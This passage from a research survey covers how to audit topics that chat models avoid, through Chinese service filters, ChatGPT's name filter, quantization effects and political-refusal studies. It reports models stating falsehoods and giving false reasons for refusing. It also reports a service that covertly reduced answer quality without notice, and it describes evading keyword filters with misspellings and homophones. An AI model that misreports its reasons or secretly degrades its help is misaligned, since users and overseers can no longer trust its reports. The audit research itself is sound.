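- At the input stage, the filter rejects the question before the service searches the web or writes anything.
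- At the search stage, the service begins a web search and then stops, either before or after the results arrive.
- At the output stage, the model writes some or all of an answer, and the service then cuts it off or hides it.

| Service | Queries blocked at least once | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Most common stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 of 240 | 59 | 61 | 66 | output (79% of blocks) |
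| Kimi | 117 | 37 | 39 | 41 | output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 28 | 30 | 30 | output (62%) |
| Qwen | 62 | 16 | 24 | 22 | input (74%) |
| Doubao | 14 | 3 | 5 | 6 | input (89%) |

These counts include any query that a service blocked even once in five runs. A rule that required blocks in at least half of the runs would give lower numbers. Kimi, for example, blocked 82 queries at the output stage, but on average it blocked each of them there in only 2.5 of the five runs.

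Input blocks were far more consistent than output blocks. Qwen blocked the same 33 queries at the input stage in all five runs, and DeepSeek, Kimi and Doubao were just as consistent. Across all the services, only 29 of the 349 queries blocked at the output stage were blocked there in every run. The difference makes sense because an input filter receives the same text in every run, while an output filter receives a new answer each time, and only some of those answers contain the material it looks for. DeepSeek's output filter often blocked answers to "Who is the leader of China?" because nearly any correct answer includes Xi's name.

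The language of the question also affects what gets blocked. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same set of queries at the input stage in both forms of Chinese, but a largely different set in English. Qwen's filter stopped two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty when they were asked in English, but the same two usually got full answers in Chinese. An auditor who compares Chinese replies from the weights with English replies from the service could easily mistake a difference between languages for a difference between the model and its filter.

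Location seems to matter less. The researchers ran tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025 and found the same blocking methods and similar consistency. The services have since changed, so the counts describe only early 2025.

### Telling a filter from a trained refusal

To a user, a filter's message can look exactly like a refusal from the model. DeepSeek showed no warning when it blocked a question at the input stage, and Doubao displayed its stock refusal as an ordinary reply. The clearest evidence was in the network traffic, where DeepSeek and Kimi sent an error that named a content filter, and Qwen sent one that specified whether the block was at the input or output stage. Doubao and Baidu-Chat sent no such error, so Ablove and colleagues had to infer the blocks from other signals, such as a pop-up that suggested changing the subject.

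The models also refused some questions themselves. The researchers counted 57 short refusals that a model wrote in full and no filter altered, 36 of them from DeepSeek. On average, the models refused these questions in about three of five runs.

Repetition alone can't identify a filter. If a model refuses a question 60% of the time, it has about an 8% chance of refusing five times in a row and a 0.6% chance of refusing ten times in a row. Ten identical refusals therefore rule out a restriction of that strength in the model, but not a stronger one. Naseh and colleagues found 66 categories in which R1 avoided all 30 of their questions. Irregular refusals don't rule out a filter either, because an output filter can be as irregular as a model.

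Changing the spelling is a better test. Every query that a service blocked at the input stage contained a keyword or combination of keywords that triggered the filter on its own. The researchers altered those keywords, using misspellings in English and words that sound alike in Chinese, until the query passed. For output blocks, they asked the model to replace the sensitive words in its answer. They got past the filters for every blocked query. If a small spelling change brings back a full answer, the cause is probably a filter that matches words, since a restriction in the weights depends more on meaning. A misspelling can sometimes get past a trained refusal too, so the auditor should make the same change to a question that the model itself refuses and check whether it still refuses.

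DeepSeek answered 88% of queries when it skipped web search but only 22% when it completed a search, excluding queries it blocked at the input stage. Search results may have brought sensitive text into the answers, or DeepSeek may have searched mainly when the question was sensitive. Asking the same questions with search switched off would separate these explanations and remove any blocks at the search stage.

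If an input filter always blocks a question about Tiananmen, the replies don't show whether the model itself would also have refused it. An auditor who finds a filter has therefore found one cause, but the model may also have been trained to avoid the topic.

### ChatGPT and the name David Mayer

Filters of this kind also exist outside China. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, it erased the text it had written and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response." 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found the same error for the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley.

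An Ars Technica article in the same database attributes the behaviour to a hard-coded filter that checks the model's output before the user receives it. The best evidence was that the names caused the error in any context, as they would with a filter that matches names. A trained restriction on a person usually depends on the request, so a model might decline to discuss a professor's private life but still translate a sentence that contains the professor's name.

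An auditor could confirm this by describing the person without naming him, for instance as a Harvard law professor who studies internet governance. If the model discusses the professor's work freely but stops when it has to write "Zittrain", the restriction applies to that string rather than to the person or his work.

Hardly anyone would have put these names on a list of sensitive topics. It would also have been hard to use one name to find another by searching for similar meanings, because the people have little in common apart from the filter.

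### When a weaker model answers

A filter can send a request to another model instead of returning an error or an apology. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the service would block some responses in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In most of those cases, according to Fortune (2026), an older and less powerful model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead. A refusal test would miss this because the user gets a fluent reply, which a judge will label "answered".

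The effect on users can still be large. Anthropic reported in the model's system card, a safety document, that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because its classifiers cause this switch. The underlying model is much more capable. The service therefore gives less help than the model could, although it doesn't strictly avoid the subject.

The service displayed a notice when it made these switches. Requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, had a different safeguard. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but with deliberately reduced effectiveness and without a notice to the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of criticism from researchers and developers,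 the company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. According to a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, flagged requests would from then on visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

Critics learned of the hidden safeguard from a paragraph in the 319-page system card, not by testing the model. Finding it by testing would probably have taken a long time. A random sample of 1,000 ordinary requests has only about a 26% chance of including even one from the affected 0.03%. Even an auditor who suspected the right subject would have needed many tasks, because a weakened answer looks like an ordinary mistake. If the safeguard cut the success rate from 80% to 60%, the auditor would need about 80 tasks on the suspected subject and 80 equally difficult tasks on another subject to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level.

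Visible switches are much easier to audit. Fable 5 switches models automatically by default, but according to an Anthropic help page, users can turn this off, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation. Auditors should test with switching off, so that every would-be switch becomes a block that a program can count. A later Anthropic help page describes the same setting for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so the problem affects more than one model.

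The auditor should also ask several questions before naming a restricted topic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, but that the same question later got a normal reply. Anthropic had no apparent reason to restrict a school textbook definition, so the classifier for dangerous biology was probably too broad. An auditor who stopped after the first test would have recorded "protein" as a restricted topic.

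### Changes made at deployment

A company can also change which topics a model avoids by compressing its weights, without adding a filter or retraining it. The best-documented case is R1-1776, the version of R1 that Perplexity retrained to remove censorship. Rager and colleagues found that a copy compressed from 16-bit to 8-bit weights refused ten clusters of political topics, while the 16-bit copy refused none of them.

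The difference appeared in both English and Chinese. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the compressed copy immediately closed its reasoning section and apologised, while the full-precision copy described the pro-democracy protests and who led them. Both copies came from the same training, so neither the training data nor a lack of knowledge can explain the difference.

Compression of this kind, called quantization, rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values, 256 for 8 bits. Suppose the allowed values are 0.01 apart and retraining has raised two weights by 0.004. The first goes from 0.500 to 0.504 and rounds back to 0.50, so the change disappears. The second goes from 0.503 to 0.507. Its old value would have rounded to 0.50, but the new one rounds to 0.51, so the change more than doubles. Rounding therefore erases some of the changes made by retraining and enlarges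 others. The paper doesn't explain why the compressed model went back to refusing, or why its refusals clustered on the subjects that Perplexity had tried to make it discuss.

The researchers saw similar refusals through Perplexity's official interface, and a Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company was running the compressed model there. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

An auditor with the weights can repeat this comparison for any open model and use it to test other settings, such as the system prompt or the software that runs the model. Without the weights, an auditor may learn more by querying the same model through several hosting companies. If one host's version refuses a topic and another's answers, the original training is an unlikely cause. If every version refuses, that is weaker evidence that training is the cause, because the hosts may all use the same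 compressed copy.

### Does the model have the information?

A model that lacks the facts about a topic may apologise, change the subject or invent something, so its ignorance is easy to mistake for a topic restriction.

The most direct test is to ask the same question again. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen five times in Simplified Chinese why China had dismissed its foreign minister, Qin Gang. One reply called his departure a normal rotation of officials, while the other four cited the official reason and reports of an extramarital affair. Ignorance can't explain the "normal rotation" reply, because the model supplied the missing facts in the other four.

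*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* applied this reasoning on a larger scale. From 960 questions on 12 sensitive Chinese topics, the researchers kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately and used 90 of these for the final test. They compiled more than 1,500 facts from the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and had another model check them. They asked each censored model every question ten times and counted a fact as found if more of the ten answers stated it correctly than contradicted it.

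They also tried to get more truthful answers by changing the form of the prompt and by altering the model with data that encourages honesty in general. None of these methods supplied information about the sensitive topics, so the additional facts must have come from the model.

| Model | Answers with a falsehood | Refusals | Facts found, ordinary questions | Facts found, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
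| Qwen3-32B | 37% | 6% | 68.8% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 45% | 18% | 26.5% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 38% | 16% | 26.1% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 44% | 20% | 41.3% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44% | 19% | 39.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4% | 0% | 97.8% | – |

All five Chinese models stated falsehoods more often than they refused. The researchers chose questions that tend to produce falsehoods, so the falsehood rates are higher than they would be for typical questions about China. But that choice doesn't weaken the evidence about what the models know. DeepSeek-R1 stated about a quarter of the facts when asked normally and 92% with the best method, so ignorance can explain at most a small part of what it left out.

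The evidence is less complete for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, where even the best method missed more than a quarter of the facts. The researchers say the model's low scores could come from stronger censorship or weaker general ability. Although recovering a fact shows that the model has it, failing to recover one doesn't show that the model lacks it.

The number of attempts matters for the same reason. If a model gives the true account in one answer out of ten, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing it at least once, and 29 attempts have a 95% chance. The answer also has to be hard to guess. A model that guesses at random will get a yes-or-no question right half the time, but it is very unlikely to guess the name of a statue that protesters built.

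Researchers can also ask a model to judge its own answers. When shown its earlier replies as if another model had written them, Qwen3-32B marked 81% of the untruthful ones and only 8% of the truthful ones as false. GPT-4.1 mini, which has no such restrictions, marked 90% and 6%. These figures exclude partly true replies, which were hard to label. The wording of the request made a big difference for the smaller model. It flagged 96% of its untruthful replies when they seemed to be another model's, but when asked to confess to inaccuracies in its own last reply, it reported them in 21% of the untruthful replies and 52% of the truthful ones.

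An auditor can use this second test even without reference facts for a newly found topic. If the model writes that no ferry sank in 1994 and then marks that statement as false, it probably has the information. If it marks the statement as true, the auditor could ask about other ferry accidents of the same size and period. A model that describes several foreign accidents in detail but gives no details about this one may be withholding information, though the training data may also have covered this accident less.

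None of these tests can detect a deliberate omission from the training data. If a developer removed every text about the sinking before training, the model would know nothing about it. The model would then have no topic restriction under the definition, even though the developer had made sure that users could not learn about the disaster from it.

### General caution

The remaining alternative is that the model avoids a topic because it is careful about a much wider class of requests. A model that won't help with any protest will also refuse to help with a protest in China. To test whether a refusal comes from this wider caution or from a political restriction, the auditor changes only the detail that should matter for a political restriction.

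*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* did this with 18 policy issues and ten models: four American, four Chinese, and two small models with public weights, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each issue appears in 12 versions, one for each combination of setting (China, a foreign democracy or an invented place), position (for or against the government) and task (organising a lawful, peaceful activity with others, or researching and writing alone). That gives 216 political requests.

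| Models | China | Foreign country | Invented place | Organising | Working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Two small open models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

The table shows how often the models explicitly refused in English. The Chinese models' refusal rate was 62 percentage points higher when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign country. In one example, Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but declined for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels. These models refused around 24% of requests about foreign countries. General caution about political activity could explain that rate, but not the additional refusals for China.

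The Chinese models also refused requests to organise 27 percentage points more often than requests to write or research alone. When the activity supported the government, refusals still rose from 24% for solo work to 54% for organising, so opposition to the government does not fully explain the difference. For non-political events such as a charity book drive, the rise was only 8 points, which suggests that organising in itself was not the main cause either, although the study had just 12 requests of this type.

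The researchers also asked the four Chinese models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. Three completed the whole task and correctly labelled 95% of the solitary criticism as not mobilising anyone. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify some requests. Confusing harmless criticism with a call to protest therefore doesn't explain the refusals.

Testing in only one language could give a misleading picture of how much place matters. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the effect of organising was nearly the same, at 29 points, but the gap between China and foreign countries shrank from 62 points to about 20. This was partly because the models deflected more often, in 23% of the political answers in Chinese compared with 2% in English. Counting deflections as avoidance widened the gap in Chinese, but it was still smaller than in English.

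The American models also refused more often about China, by 23 points. The reason may be user safety, since organising a protest is riskier in Shanghai than in Atlanta, but the experiment can't confirm that. The result does show that a gap in refusals between two places is not by itself evidence that a state influenced the developer.

The study also tried to compare the two countries' models directly, and this result is much weaker. The researchers matched 58 politically harmful requests, on subjects such as rigging elections, with 58 equally severe harmful requests that had nothing to do with politics. They then calculated

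difference = (C_political − U_political) − (C_other − U_other)

where C and U are the average refusal rates of the Chinese and American models. Suppose the Chinese models refused 70% of the political requests and 90% of the others, while the American models refused 50% and 88%. The difference would be (70 − 50) − (90 − 88) = 18 points, which would mean that the Chinese models' extra caution was mostly about politics.

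The actual estimate was 18.4 points, with p = 0.243. The researchers calculated the p-value by considering all 70 ways of dividing the eight models into two groups of four. In 17 of the 70 divisions, the difference was at least as large as the real one, so a result like this would not be unusual if nationality made no difference. The estimate also depends heavily on which American models are included. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, it falls to −0.9 points.

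These two results are compatible. The first compares each model with itself, which cancels out the model's general tendency to refuse, while the second compares models from eight companies, which differ in many ways besides their country. Auditors therefore have a strong reason to write matched versions of a question before trying to explain a difference between two developers. To test the ferry restriction, an auditor could ask the same question with the sinking moved to another country, then ask about a different embarrassing event in the first country.

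However, matched requests don't show whether a restriction comes from training or from a filter. The study counted blocks by a provider's content review as refusals, so the 62-point difference may combine the effects of both. The two small open models also refused requests about China more often, by about 15 points on average, which suggests that some of the effect is in the weights. But that average combines one Chinese and one American model, so it is rough evidence at best.

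### What can be said about intent

Finding the cause of an avoided topic narrows down what the model's developer may have intended but seldom proves it. A filter is better evidence of a deliberate policy than a refusal from the model's weights, because somebody chose to install it. Yet a deliberate filter can block a topic by accident. In its first statement about the David Mayer error, OpenAI suggested that ChatGPT might withhold information to protect people's privacy. In its second, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, it said that a tool had "mistakenly flagged this name". OpenAI fixed the error for that name, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several other names still caused it, which looks more like a policy about those people.

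Perplexity's case is a stronger warning against inferring intent from behaviour. The company had retrained the model so that it would discuss Tiananmen Square, but its service refused to. Anyone who judged by the replies alone would have concluded that the company wanted these refusals.

Rager and colleagues say that their crawler can't show whether a restriction in the weights came from deliberate training or accidental generalisation, and that distinguishing the two requires the training data. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* offers three possible explanations for why the Chinese models refuse even harmless criticism, but its experiment with matched requests can't show which is right. Developers may restrict more than the law requires because they are unsure what it forbids, training against other harms may have spread to politics, or the models may have absorbed the attitudes of state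 media from their training text. Only the first explanation involves a decision about political speech.

Laws can give a company a motive to block topics. Chinese rules require generative AI services to "uphold the core socialist values", and Ablove and colleagues cite reports that authorities ordered two services to close in 2023 for operating without meeting the legal requirements. This motive, together with an error code that names a content filter, makes it very likely that the blocks on Tiananmen are deliberate. The same kind of evidence is much weaker for an obscure topic that no rule mentions and that a filter may have caught because of one word.

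The best evidence of intent comes from developers themselves. We know why Fable 5 gave weaker help with frontier AI development because Anthropic described the safeguard in its system card and defended it as a way to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms", as Goldman reports. Internal documents, a leaked keyword list or the training data could show intent at other companies.

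Without such evidence, an auditor should claim only what the tests support. Suppose the hosted service blocks questions about the ferry sinking in all ten runs, the same model run from its public weights answers them, and the service answers the same questions about a foreign ferry. The auditor can then report that the company runs a filter that blocks questions about this disaster. The auditor would need to know what the filter's designers meant it to block before claiming that the company set out to hide the disaster.

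## What studies of commercial chat models have found

Most studies of commercial chat models test a list of subjects that the researchers already suspected were restricted. These studies are still useful to an auditor who has no list, because they document real restrictions that a good search should find.

### Flyers and limericks about rulers

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compares how willing models are to criticise different governments. In March 2026, the Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The tests covered ten places, five of which enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey). The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws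 or hardly enforce them.

For each place, the Board chose four targets: a high office, a named person, a governing institution and the government as a whole. It made seven requests about each target and repeated each request five times, which produced 13,524 replies, excluding technical failures. Two of the requests were for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were for a yes-or-no opinion, and two were for a justification of violence or a joke about it.

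The Board sent all requests in English from an Australian internet address, through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. It turned off the services' optional content filters and received no error messages that named a filter, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves. Users of the companies' own apps may get different results.

The Board found that models refused 34% of requests to criticize the restrictive governments and 14% of requests to criticize the permissive ones. Models refused 41% of opinion requests for both groups, so asking only for opinions would not have revealed this gap. Refusal rates for requests about violence were also similar, at 92% and 94%.

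The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, although ten places is a small sample. The restrictive places had the four highest refusal rates and the sixth-highest, while Taiwan, in the permissive group, had the fifth-highest. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten places as the restrictive group, only two would give that group refusal rates ranked at least this high.

The gap varied greatly between models:

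| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

An American model has the largest gap in the table, so a developer's home country is a poor predictor of which models avoid criticising foreign governments. Models from the same company can also differ completely, as the two Gemini models do. Claude Opus 4.1, which is not in the table, refused about 55% of requests even for the permissive places.

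Some refusals concerned particular rulers. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, and all five for each of the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. It wrote all five flyers against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and all five against Donald Trump. Five attempts per ruler are too few to measure a refusal rate precisely, but the difference between five refusals and none is hard to explain by chance.

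The models often gave false reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write a flyer against Erdoğan on the grounds that it couldn't target world leaders, adding "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it wrote all five flyers against Trump and all five against King Charles III. An auditor who believed the explanation would record a general rule against criticising politicians and miss the restriction on particular ones.

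The labelling looks reliable because the Board's classifiers agreed with human reviewers on 97% of 390 test replies. The classifiers counted a flyer as a refusal when it praised its target, so the refusal figures include some deflections.

The companies have said little about the findings. Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, reports that the Associated Press emailed several of them and got no immediate replies. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* notes that the Board has no formal way to influence the companies it tested. The Board relies on Meta for funding, though it says in its report that Meta had no role in the research.

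Newer models may behave differently. In the InfoOps Bench comparison, Claude Opus 5 complied with requests critical of China more often than with harmless ones, while the Board's results for older Claude models would suggest the opposite.

### Questions about Chinese politics

The Board asked models to write criticism, which a model might decline to do while still explaining the facts. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested whether models would give the facts. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions, nearly all in the form "Please tell me about" followed by a person, event, law or organisation.

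Pan and Xu drew the questions from events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that China blocked individually before it blocked the whole site. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations, in both Simplified Chinese and English. They tested Baidu's Ernie Bot only in Chinese.

In Chinese, the four Chinese models refused much more often than the others:

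| Model | Version from | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models | 2023–2025 | 0–2.8% |

The Chinese models refused less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between the two groups of models. The gap between the groups also narrowed considerably on 30 less sensitive questions, about topics like Mao Zedong or China's charity law, so general technical weakness can't explain most of the refusals.

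In this study, a reply counts as a refusal if it has fewer than 100 characters and contains a phrase such as "sorry" or "I do not know". The rule agreed with other labels more than 90% of the time, but it counts honest admissions of ignorance as refusals and misses long refusals. A separate measure of completely inaccurate answers catches some of what the rule misses. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models included in that measure. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

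The wording of some questions may have affected the results. For instance, Pan and Xu's question list calls Ai Weiwei a "pro-democracy activist", and they acknowledge that calling him an artist might have produced a different reply. But Hyperallergic reported that DeepSeek also refused a plain "Who is Ai Weiwei?", which suggests that the label isn't the only cause in his case.

BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues such as the treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans, and then protests. It refused least on historical events, leaders and policies. The other Chinese models followed a similar order. A search of a Chinese model is therefore likely to find more restrictions on named protests and dissidents than on famous leaders.

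### Political figures from many countries

Noels and colleagues cover more of the world but test older models. They collected 156,486 replies about political figures from 14 models in the six official UN languages. Only 3.3% were refusals, so the differences between models are more informative than the overall rate.

Two Russian models, Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian. They also refused questions about people born in Russia most often. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about people born in China than about people from elsewhere, and Gemini with its default safety filters refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Several of the 14 models therefore avoid domestic politics more than foreign politics, although many show no such pattern.

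The researchers sorted refusals by how the service produced them. An error message or the same reply to many questions suggests a filter, while varied wording suggests that the model wrote the refusal. GigaChat and YandexGPT often returned stock replies. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT offered a link to Yandex's search page and said that many websites had information on the topic. Some of the Russian restrictions may therefore come from filters in the service rather than from the models' weights.

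Measuring omission is harder, because the researchers first have to decide what a complete answer should contain. Noels and colleagues used agreement between models as a substitute for a reference text:

1. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each description and recorded whether it said that the person had advanced or violated norms from three sets: the UN's development goals, human rights, and international crimes such as genocide.
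2. If at least 80% of the models that gave a valid description mentioned a particular contribution or violation, the researchers treated it as something every model should mention.
3. A model that left it out received a mark for omission.

This comparison can detect a single model that omits a well-known war crime, but it can miss an omission that several models share. If all 14 models describe a person, a crime counts only when at least 12 of them mention it. If the three Chinese models all leave it out, only 11 of 14 (79%) mention it, so none of the three is marked as omitting it. If one of the three refuses the question instead, 11 of the remaining 13 (85%) mention the crime, and the other two are marked. Comparing the answers with a reference text would avoid this problem.

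The sample for China is also tiny, since only 9 of the 57 figures born there had a crime, or opposition to one, that enough models mentioned in English. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan refused few questions about Chinese figures but had a high omission rate for them, which is consistent with avoiding topics without openly refusing. However, Wenxiaoyan also gives shorter answers than most models, and shorter answers could raise the omission rate regardless of whom they describe.

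Excluding false answers could also hide restrictions. Noels and colleagues set aside replies that described the wrong person, because they thought a company was unlikely to make its model invent things deliberately. These replies made up 8.8% of the total, more than twice the share of refusals. They would discard the reply that described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist as a mistake, whereas Pan and Xu count it as a sign of censorship. Either choice can be wrong for a single reply. It would help to compare how often a model invents facts about dissidents and about equally obscure people.

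### How much the language matters

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* asks 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's political status in Traditional Chinese and in English. Its author, Ju-Chun Ko, is a member of Taiwan's parliament. An answer passes if it acknowledges Taiwan's self-government and sovereignty and avoids phrases associated with the Chinese government's position. The table shows the number of passing answers, out of ten, for some of the models.

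| Model | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 |

Ko says that 15 of the 17 models showed measurable language bias, but only 12 scored differently in the two languages, most of them by one or two questions. Only DeepSeek Chat's difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046), and that p-value comes from an approximation that is unreliable for so few questions. DeepSeek Chat passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English, and there were no questions where the reverse happened. If both directions were equally likely, all four would go the same way one time in eight, so even this difference could easily be due to chance.

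That makes Ko's most striking conclusion hard to accept. Because three Chinese models scored lower in English, he suggests that their developers deliberately tuned them to spread the Chinese government's narrative abroad. For two of the three, the difference was a single question, and Ko calls the explanation speculative.

The scoring also measures something different from avoidance. An answer fails automatically if it contains certain phrases, including "One China principle", so a model could fail for accurately explaining Beijing's position. Even if it described both sides' claims, it would get the same mark as a model that recites a slogan. The low scores of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max are more convincing because their answers endorsed China's claim outright. Qwen3 Max's service returned an error instead of an answer to several questions, which suggests a filter.

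According to news coverage, American models' answers also vary with the language used. Tang covers research, published in *Nature* in May 2026, in which ChatGPT said in English that China is generally not considered a democracy but said in Chinese that the answer depends on how one defines democracy. Osmonbekov (2026), in Fortune's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

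Even the script of a prompt can affect which topics a model avoids. Noels and colleagues cite earlier work by Ahmed and Knockel, in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when asked in Simplified Chinese but not in Traditional Chinese. Ko used only Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan, so the benchmark may understate how much the American models change. An auditor who can test only a few languages should include both scripts for China-related topics.

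### How much of the list Chinese rules reveal

China is unusual in publishing rules that describe what its chat services must avoid. The main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. As quoted by Pan and Xu, Article 4 prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, or involves "inciting separatism or undermining national unity and social stability". Article 17 requires a security assessment and registration before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. According to CEIAS, 611 services had registered by November 2025.

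A technical document published in March 2024, TC260-003, explains what the assessment involves. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European organisations, describes it as setting a clear standard for the assessment in Article 17. The translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has separate sections for three things a provider needs:

- a keyword library
- a bank of questions for testing the content a model generates
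- a bank of questions for testing when the model refuses to answer

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a later national standard on the same subject from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, says it lists 31 safety risks and requires at least 2,000 test questions as well as the keyword library. That would be about 65 questions per risk if they were spread evenly.

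A refusal test bank contains questions for checking a model's refusals, so it is close to the answer key an auditor would want. But the rules only require companies to have one. They don't list the questions, so two companies can write different ones.

The published categories allow a much rougher check. A search of a registered Chinese service that found no restriction related to separatism would almost certainly be incomplete. But an auditor couldn't use the category "harming the nation's image" to tell whether a particular ferry disaster is restricted. The categories also couldn't show that a reported restriction is false, because almost any embarrassing event might fit one of them.

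The rules also describe what companies should do, which is not always what their models do. In the tests by Ablove and colleagues, Baidu-Chat blocked far more queries than Doubao, although both operate under the same law. A company may comply without its model refusing anything. Pan and Xu quote a description of official audits that check for "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions, and repeating the government's position might count as appropriate. An auditor should therefore compare the categories with all forms of avoidance, not only refusals.

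### Four explanations and their predictions

Researchers disagree about why these patterns exist. State pressure, training data, legal caution and ordinary safety tuning could each make a model avoid a topic, but they predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Predicted pattern | Closest match in the studies |
|---|---|---|
| State pressure on the developer | More avoidance in models from that country, in every language | Chinese models refuse far more of Pan and Xu's questions in both languages |
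| Training data | More avoidance in the censored language, whoever made the model | Some American models are more favourable to Beijing in Chinese |
| Legal caution | More avoidance about places that punish criticism | 34% against 14% in the Oversight Board's tests |
| Ordinary safety tuning | More avoidance of risky tasks, wherever they are set | Models refuse over 90% of requests about violence for both groups of places |

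The case for state pressure is strongest for Chinese models. Among the Board's opinion questions that DeepSeek-R1 answered, it gave favourable answers to 84% of those about China but only 2% of those about Turkey. Both countries punish criticism of their leaders, so legal caution alone would produce similar answers for both. Pan and Xu also provide direct evidence that the state has changed how companies build these systems. They quote the Chinese internet regulator's account of a 2025 campaign in which BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive content.

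The timing of the rules adds only a little evidence that they led models to refuse. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused 10% of questions, while the later models refused 32% to 60%. But ChatGLM is a single model, and its academic origins might explain its lower refusal rate equally well. Pan and Xu present the study as observational and don't claim that the regulation caused the refusals.

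Their argument against training data as the cause of the refusals is also less decisive than it appears. They reason that if censored Chinese text were the cause, the models should refuse much more in Chinese than in English. But a model can apply what it learns in one language to another, and a Chinese developer may filter its English data as well. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* reports that the October 2023 draft of the technical document would have made companies blacklist any source in which more than 5% of the content was illegal or inappropriate. Choosing training data under such a rule is itself a response to state pressure, so the first two explanations overlap.

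Training data is a more natural explanation of the language effect in American models, because China's rules don't govern how OpenAI or Anthropic trains them. The *Nature* study found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots' answers, according to Tang.

Legal caution fits the Board's overall result but not some of the details. Taiwan has strong protections for free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests to criticise its authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 82.5% and 47.5%. The same table appears to list the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT labels in the wrong order, since reordering them makes it match the rates in the text, but the Claude figures aren't affected. If refusals depended only on the law, the rates for Taiwan and Japan would be similar. Conversely, Turkey restricts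 speech, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick both wrote every flyer against Erdoğan.

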